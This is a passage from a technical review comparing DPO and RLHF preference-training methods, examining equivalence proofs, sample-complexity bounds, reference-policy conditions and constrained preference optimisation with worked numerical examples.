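Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is less likely than a reward model of the same size to be able to express its target. This would put many real systems in the second row of the table, where RLHF has the advantage.

### Why online training still does better

Swamy and colleagues tested the equivalence on models that nearly met its conditions. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The policies and the reward models started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same preference data. To rule out differences between optimisers, they used the DPO loss for both the offline and the online method. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair.

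With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO won more comparisons than offline DPO after the same number of gradient steps. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, even without new human labels. Online training also did better than offline training when Swamy and colleagues scored the policies by their fit to the preference data plus a KL penalty, instead of using GPT-4o.

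This is puzzling because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. Swamy and colleagues test several explanations:

- Online training might regularise better. But both versions used the same regulariser, and adding a reverse KL penalty to DPO in earlier work had not closed the whole gap.
- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, even if they carry no new information. But nearly tripling the amount of online data, using additional prompts, barely improved the win rate.
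- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved the DPO policy when all the preference data came from a single model.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The experiments support this, but the reward models were already more accurate on held-out pairs from the original dataset, which the explanation does not account for.

Swamy and colleagues compared the accuracy of three models: an ordinary reward model, one that had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also involves π_ref. Accuracy fell from each model to the next, and the models ranked in the same order when used to pick the best of many generated summaries. Even with the same starting network and data, the policy learned a worse reward than the reward model did, which suggests that the difference arises in reward learning.

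The paper's preferred explanation is a generation–verification gap, meaning that it is easier to recognise a good response than to produce one. In its maze example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must choose the right direction at every point. If networks learn simple functions from less data, the first stage of RLHF can find a simple reward, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search the whole policy class. According to the 2026 version of the paper, RLHF therefore needs less data.

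They also prove that DPO would return the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, provided the relevant reward and policy are available. But the only practical way they know to impose that restriction is to train a reward model first.

A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This is some evidence that the reward is simple and suggests that judging summaries is easy for these models, but it does not measure how hard writing them is. Swamy and colleagues say this explanation has the most support and the least evidence against it of those they considered.

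The online runs also differ from the exact second stage of RLHF in ways that might contribute to the gap. Each new pair contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of 25 summaries and has a single label, so the loss ignores the size of the reward difference and keeps falling as the difference between the summaries' log-ratios grows. The policy that minimises this loss is generally not the one that maximises J with the fitted reward. When online training follows offline DPO, the DPO policy also becomes the new reference, so the final policy can move further from the original reference.

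### How much data each method needs

The argument about simple rewards is about finite data, and Shi and colleagues prove a version of it. In their task, a response has two tokens, and the reward depends on only k of the d features of the first token, with k much smaller than d. The reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters, and both can express their targets. With n comparisons, the mean squared error in the learned reward differences is

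- at most of order √(k log d / n) for a reward model with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights, and
- at least of order d/n for DPO.

The reward model can be learned from less data than the policy because most features are irrelevant to the reward, whereas the policy's target for the first token also includes the value of what may follow, which can depend on all d features. This difference disappears if the target does not include the value of later tokens. Shi and colleagues note that a linear reward model and a log-linear policy with the same features have the same target and need the same amount of data.

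The rates imply that the theorem shows an advantage for RLHF only on small datasets, a limit that Shi and colleagues do not emphasise. The lower bound on DPO's error exceeds the upper bound on the reward model's error only when n is below about d²/(k log d). For d = 1,000 and k = 5, ignoring constants, that is about 29,000 comparisons. With more data, the theorem no longer shows that the reward model is more accurate. For the loss of J, RLHF's upper bound has a fourth root instead of a square root, so the bounds separate the methods only up to about 3,000 comparisons, again ignoring constants and the geometry of the data.

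Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, once with labels for overall quality and once with labels for safety. Reward learning outperformed DPO's implicit reward on both tasks as the datasets became smaller. The advantage of reward learning is therefore not limited to artificial tasks, but this test covers only one small model and one dataset.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give bounds that depend on the size of each class. Their reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and their policy is log-linear with d_P features. They measure the loss of expected reward without the KL penalty, so both methods also pay a cost for staying near π_ref. Apart from that cost, and ignoring logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features, the bounds are

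- √(d_R / n) for RLHF, and
- d_P / (βn) for DPO.

RLHF therefore benefits when the reward has fewer dimensions than the policy. Nika and colleagues consider this more likely when a response consists of many successive decisions. DPO's bound falls faster as n grows, but it becomes very large when β is small. If β is set to √(d_P/n), as they recommend, DPO's bound becomes √(d_P/n), and the comparison depends only on the dimensions of the reward and the policy.

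For a fixed β and equal dimensions d, DPO's bound is smaller than RLHF's once the number of comparisons n exceeds d/β², which is 100,000 when d = 1,000 and β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues take this to mean that RLHF is better with little data and DPO with a lot. But if the reward and the policy use the same features and π_ref is also log-linear, the reward and policy classes have the same limits, and both methods return the same policy from any dataset. The difference between the bounds then comes from the proofs, not the methods, so the bounds are a better guide when d_R and d_P differ.

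Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that the reward class cannot express. If every true reward is within ε of the best linear approximation, RLHF's bound has an extra term of 2ε that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term is no larger than that, and it is also at most a constant times

β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*),

where π_θ* is the best log-linear policy. If the policy class contains π*, this is zero, which agrees with the third row of the table by Shi and colleagues.

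If the policy class does not contain π*, Nika and colleagues suggest shrinking β as the dataset grows, which removes the extra term as long as the KL divergence stays bounded. The divergence may not stay bounded, because π* also changes with β. In the one-parameter family, suppose C has a reward of 1 and A and B have 0. No value of θ can raise the probability of C above one third, so the best available policy is π_ref. As β shrinks, π* puts almost all its probability on C, and the divergence grows roughly as 2/(3β). β times the divergence is about 0.56 at β = 0.1 and approaches two thirds as β shrinks further. This is the amount of J lost because the policy class is too small, and neither more data nor a smaller β removes it.

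## A reference model that favours the worse response

A reference policy can have full support and still prefer the worse of two responses. The KL penalty then pulls the trained policy towards the worse response, and the RLHF optimum may give the rejected response more often than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF stop being equivalent in exactly these cases. Their theorem, published at ICML in 2026, would make the equivalence depend on how good π_ref is, whereas the general proof requires only full support. A two-response example contradicts the theorem. The example does not refute the paper's separate concern that the optimum shared by DPO and RLHF may not be worth reaching.

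### The condition on the reference policy

For a pair in the dataset, let

δ(π) = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x).

This is positive when the policy gives the preferred response more often than the rejected one. Let Δr be the true reward of y_w minus that of y_l. The formula for the optimal policy gives

δ(π*) = δ(π_ref) + Δr/β.

Yang and colleagues require δ(π*) to be positive for every pair, which means

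δ(π_ref) > −Δr/β.

They prove that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds throughout the dataset. On a conference slide, Yang and colleagues shorten this to "DPO = RLHF iff" the inequality holds.

Suppose π_ref gives y_w a probability of 0.1 and y_l a probability of 0.9, and the reward gap and β are both 1. Then δ(π_ref) is about −2.2, so it fails the condition, which requires a value above −1. The RLHF optimum has a δ of about −1.2 and gives y_w a probability of only 0.23. To satisfy the condition, π_ref would have to give y_w a probability above 0.27. Lowering β below about 0.46 would also satisfy it, without changing π_ref.

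According to the main text of the paper, the condition is essential to DPO's derivation, which substitutes π* into the Bradley–Terry formula. But the substitution "holds regardless of the sign" of δ(π*), as the paper says in an appendix, because the formula contains only the difference δ(π*) − δ(π_ref), which equals Δr/β whichever response π* favours. The appendix argues instead that the DPO loss keeps falling as δ(π) rises, so DPO's optimum is at infinity, while RLHF's is finite and may be negative.

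### Testing the theorem

To prove that the equivalence fails whenever the condition does, Yang and colleagues start from π* and multiply the odds of y_w against y_l by e^(2ε) on the offending pair. The loss on that pair changes by

log[ σ(Δr) / σ(Δr + 2βε) ],

which is negative. They conclude that π* does not minimise the DPO loss.

The reference policy does not appear in this expression. The step uses only δ(π*) − δ(π_ref) = Δr/β, which is true for every reference policy with full support, and does not use the violated condition. It would apply equally if π_ref were evenly split or favoured y_w by nine to one. So if the step were valid, it would refute the equivalence even in the cases the theorem covers.

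The loss falls because the calculation counts only labels that favour y_w. When labels are unanimous like this, the gap diverges under any reference policy. But with a reward gap of 1, people should choose y_l 27 per cent of the time. If ε is ½ in the example, the loss on a label for y_w falls from 0.31 to 0.13, and the loss on a label for y_l rises from 1.31 to 2.13. With labels split 73 to 27, the average loss rises from 0.582 to 0.665, so the change makes the policy worse.

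The other half of the proof, that the condition is sufficient, needs labels in both directions. It treats π* as a stationary point of the loss because π* reproduces the Bradley–Terry probabilities. That is correct only if labels for y_l balance the push from labels for y_w. With labels for y_w alone, the loss still has a slope of −0.27 at π* in the example. The two halves of the proof therefore assume different data. These are the results for a reward gap of 1 and β = 1 when the data are the same throughout:

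| Probability of y_w under π_ref | Condition | RLHF optimum | DPO, labels at the 73% rate | DPO, unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Fails | 0.23 | 0.23 | Tends to 1 |
| 0.5 | Holds | 0.73 | 0.73 | Tends to 1 |
| 0.9 | Holds | 0.96 | 0.96 | Tends to 1 |

In every row, DPO matches RLHF if the labels occur at their true rates and does not match it if they are unanimous. Whether π_ref meets the condition does not affect the result in either column.

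The condition also cannot hold for every entry of a dataset that contains the same pair labelled both ways. Swapping y_w and y_l reverses the signs of δ(π_ref) and Δr, so the condition requires δ(π_ref) to be above −Δr/β for the original entry and below it for the swapped one. The condition makes sense only if y_w means the response that most people prefer, even when a particular entry is labelled the other way.

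Chen, Malladi and colleagues had already published the correct result in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They give one formula for the policy that results from perfect optimisation of either DPO or RLHF, and it applies however π_ref ranks the pair. If a share α of people prefer y_w, the odds of y_w against y_l are the reference odds multiplied by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). In the example, the odds are 1/9 times e, or 0.30, which again gives y_w a probability of 23 per cent.

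### Better than the reference but still the wrong way round

Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference but still favour the rejected response:

δ(π_ref) < δ(π) < 0.

In the example, these are the policies that give y_w between 10 and 50 per cent, including the RLHF optimum at 23 per cent. The RLHF optimum is in this space whenever δ(π*) is negative, because a positive reward gap always raises δ above its reference value. A policy can therefore be in this space without departing from RLHF. The paper acknowledges in another appendix that RLHF would also prefer y_l here, and calls this the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence.

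They also argue that DPO can become trapped in this space because its gradient weakens. A label for y_w raises δ(π) with a weight of

σ( −β[δ(π) − δ(π_ref)] ).

The weight starts at one half for every pair. By the time the policy assigns both responses equal probability, the weight has fallen to σ(βδ(π_ref)), or 0.10 in the example. The more strongly π_ref favours y_l, the smaller the weight is when the policy's ranking is about to reverse.

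With unanimous labels, the weight never reaches zero and δ(π) eventually becomes positive, so "trapped" overstates the problem. In a simplified model where δ(π) moves at a rate proportional to the weight, reaching an even split in the example takes 2.3 times as long as it would at the initial weight. With β = 0.1 and δ(π_ref) = −47, the ratio is about 12. If the labels arrive at their true rates, training stops at δ(π*), as the equivalence requires.

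Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, had earlier called this weakening "premature satisfaction". In their example, β is 1, δ(π_ref) is −3, and training has raised δ(π) to −1. The weight has already fallen to 0.12, although the policy still prefers the rejected response. Whether this is premature depends on the goal. If the preferred response's true win rate is 88 per cent, the reward gap is 2 and the policy has just reached the RLHF optimum.

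Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces δ(π_ref) with zero in the loss whenever it is negative. They abbreviate it to HyPO, but it is unrelated to Song and colleagues' method of the same name. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO on chat benchmarks. The change also moves the optimum. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.1 for y_w and 0.9 for y_l, and labels favour y_w 73 per cent of the time. The optimal policy then produces y_w about 65 per cent of the time under Hybrid-DPO, compared with 23 per cent under DPO and RLHF.

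### Whether the shared optimum is worth having

A developer who wants y_w to be the more likely response will be unhappy with a policy that gives it 23 per cent of the time. But this is an objection to J with β = 1, not to DPO. If the reward is 1 for y_w and 0 for the other response, the reference policy scores 0.10 on J and the optimum scores 0.16. An even split scores −0.01, which is worse than no training. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives y_w 99.96 per cent of the time under both DPO and RLHF.

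Yang and colleagues reply that RLHF makes the problem easier to diagnose, while DPO's loss curve hides it. They are right that a low DPO loss doesn't show which response the policy ranks higher. Contextual preference accuracy, the measure of relative odds that Wills and colleagues use, doesn't show this either, since it counts moving y_w from 10 to 23 per cent as a success. But developers can monitor the ranking with almost no extra computation, because computing the DPO loss already requires the policy's log-probabilities for both responses.

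How often the shared optimum favours the worse response depends heavily on how one estimates the rewards. For Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues report that the condition fails for 45.5 per cent of pairs. Their average Δr/β is only 0.20, which implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with that advantage wins only 50.5 per cent of comparisons. If the better response won four in five, Δr/β would be 13.9 and, assuming δ(π_ref) is roughly normally distributed, the condition would fail for about a third of pairs.

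Chen and colleagues find a far lower rate of misranking on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several judgements per pair. They estimate the rewards from the share of people who chose each response, then calculate how often the ideal policy would rank the pair correctly. The median over a range of β is 99 per cent for three of their four models and 93 per cent for the fourth. These estimates probably err in the other direction, towards too few misrankings, because the estimated reward gap is very large whenever a small panel happens to agree. The models and data also differ, but the contrast is large enough to make 45.5 per cent a poor general estimate.

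Length also affects the rankings, since long responses usually have lower probabilities. Yang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 46.7 for δ(π_ref). If each token has a probability of one half, 67 extra tokens would produce a difference that large. A reference model may therefore assign a higher probability to a rejected response merely because it is shorter. A language model will almost never produce either exact text again, so the ranking of one pair provides little evidence of how often the model gives good answers.

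### Constrained preference optimisation

To force the ranking to be right, Yang and colleagues add a term to J: the average of δ(π) over the dataset, multiplied by a coefficient γ. From this they derive constrained preference optimisation (CPO), whose loss on a pair is

−log σ( β[δ(π) − δ(π_ref)] − m ), with m = γ · [ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ].

The margin m requires the policy to move further from π_ref before the loss on a pair becomes small. In the original derivation, m contains the probabilities under the new optimum, which are unknown. CPO replaces them with the reference probabilities.

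This replacement can make a large difference when π_ref rarely gives y_w. In the example, the paper's formula for the CPO optimum is guaranteed to rank the responses correctly if γ exceeds about 0.11. At γ = 0.25, the formula gives y_w a probability of 83 per cent, but maximising the constrained objective exactly gives it only 45 per cent, so y_w would still come second. The paper bounds the error from the replacement, but the bound assumes a γ below about 0.007 here, which is far too small for the guarantee to apply.

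For language models, the formula for m also needs rescaling. The experiments used γ = 0.25. With that value, if a whole response has a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, the margin is at least 2.5 × 10⁴⁹, and every pair would keep its full weight throughout any realistic training run. The implementation therefore presumably normalises the probabilities, perhaps by length.

A second version, E-CPOC, sets an explicit minimum for δ(π). The paper calls it equivalent to RLHF with the same constraint, but defines equivalence as having a δ at least as large as that of the constrained optimum. A policy can meet this definition while moving much further from π_ref than the constrained optimum does. Neither version restores equivalence with ordinary RLHF, since both deliberately change the objective.

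### Training from a corrupted reference

With an ordinary reference model, CPO's advantage was small. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 26.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1 for DPO and 25.9 for SimPO, which uses no reference policy. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, CPO won 32.6 per cent and DPO 28.9. The chosen γ was the best of seven values tested on AlpacaEval 2, so the comparison on that benchmark may somewhat overstate CPO's advantage.

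Yang and colleagues then made the reference worse deliberately. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, and used the result as both the starting model and π_ref. They trained DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs, with the original labels:

| Share of data used for corruption | Pairs that violate the condition | DPO, length-controlled win rate | CPO, length-controlled win rate |
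|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO clearly does better with this kind of starting model. It still loses performance, since the same judge, GPT-4.1, gave it 34.0 per cent with the uncorrupted reference. DPO's score of 25.1 per cent came from an older judge, so subtracting 17.2 from it would not measure the damage.

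Yang and colleagues read these results as support for their theorem, but their experiments include no RLHF run to compare with DPO's optimum. They also changed the starting model along with the reference, so a low score may just reflect a worse starting model. Corruption raised the share of violating pairs only from 45.5 to 52.9 per cent, yet CPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.5 points to 10.4. Even allowing for the change of judge, the share of violating pairs seems unlikely to explain such a large increase.

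The training curves show more about the speed of training than about where the loss is minimised. No pair is in the undesirable space at the start, when the policy equals the reference. During training, pairs enter the space, and some leave it when δ(π) becomes positive. With CPO most of them leave quickly, while with DPO many remain with δ(π) just below zero. If each pair has a single label and appears on its own, the exact minimum of the DPO loss lies far outside this space. Training had not gone far enough to reverse the pairs that remain. CPO's margin gives these pairs more weight, so CPO moves them further in the same number of steps.

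A comparison within the paper also conflicts with the results for Hybrid-DPO. Yang and colleagues tested the same rule as Hybrid-DPO, setting negative values of δ(π_ref) to zero in DPO. It scored 23.9 per cent with the uncorrupted reference, ten points below CPO. The two papers used different training settings, and the benefit of this rule may depend on them.

### How seldom DPO reverses the reference model's rankings

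The slow reversal also occurs when the reference has not been corrupted. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they examined scored below 60 per cent on common datasets. On AlpacaFarm, two DPO models scored 42 per cent, while Llama 2 Chat and Gemma 7B IT, both trained with RLHF, scored 40 per cent. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised all four to 53 or 54 per cent. Models trained with either method ranked responses far less accurately than the ideal policy would, so poor ranking does not distinguish DPO from RLHF in practice.

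"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" tracks how rankings change when GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B are trained with DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. At the lowest validation loss, Pythia had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because training widened the gaps in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after the model had begun to overfit.

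If π_ref favours the rejected response by a log-probability margin of c = −δ(π_ref), the policy ranks the pair correctly only when its DPO loss is at most −log σ(βc). For the example with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.11 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 and c = 47, it must fall to about 0.009. Training can therefore reduce the average loss considerably without correcting most of the wrong rankings.

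Later papers differ on whether to give difficult pairs more weight. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 54.7 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 48.2 per cent for DPO, while a version that emphasised wrongly ranked pairs did worse than DPO. FocalPO and CPO single out different pairs, so this does not directly contradict the results for CPO. At the start of training, the implicit reward is zero for every response, so it ranks no pair wrongly, even where the reference model strongly favours the rejected response.

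*Pre-DPO* (2025) changes the reference instead. It trains the initial model once, then retrains the initial model with the result as π_ref, and reports consistent gains over DPO and SimPO. At the ideal optimum, a second round has the same effect as a smaller β, as in the earlier three-response example. Two rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one at β = ½, and would raise the probability of y_w from 23 to 45 per cent here.

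Reversing more rankings does not always improve the generated text. When Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia 2.8B during DPO training, its ranking accuracy and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, at first rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. They found the same pattern when they varied the weight of π_ref in the loss. They suspect that widening the gaps too far damages abilities the model acquired in pre-training.
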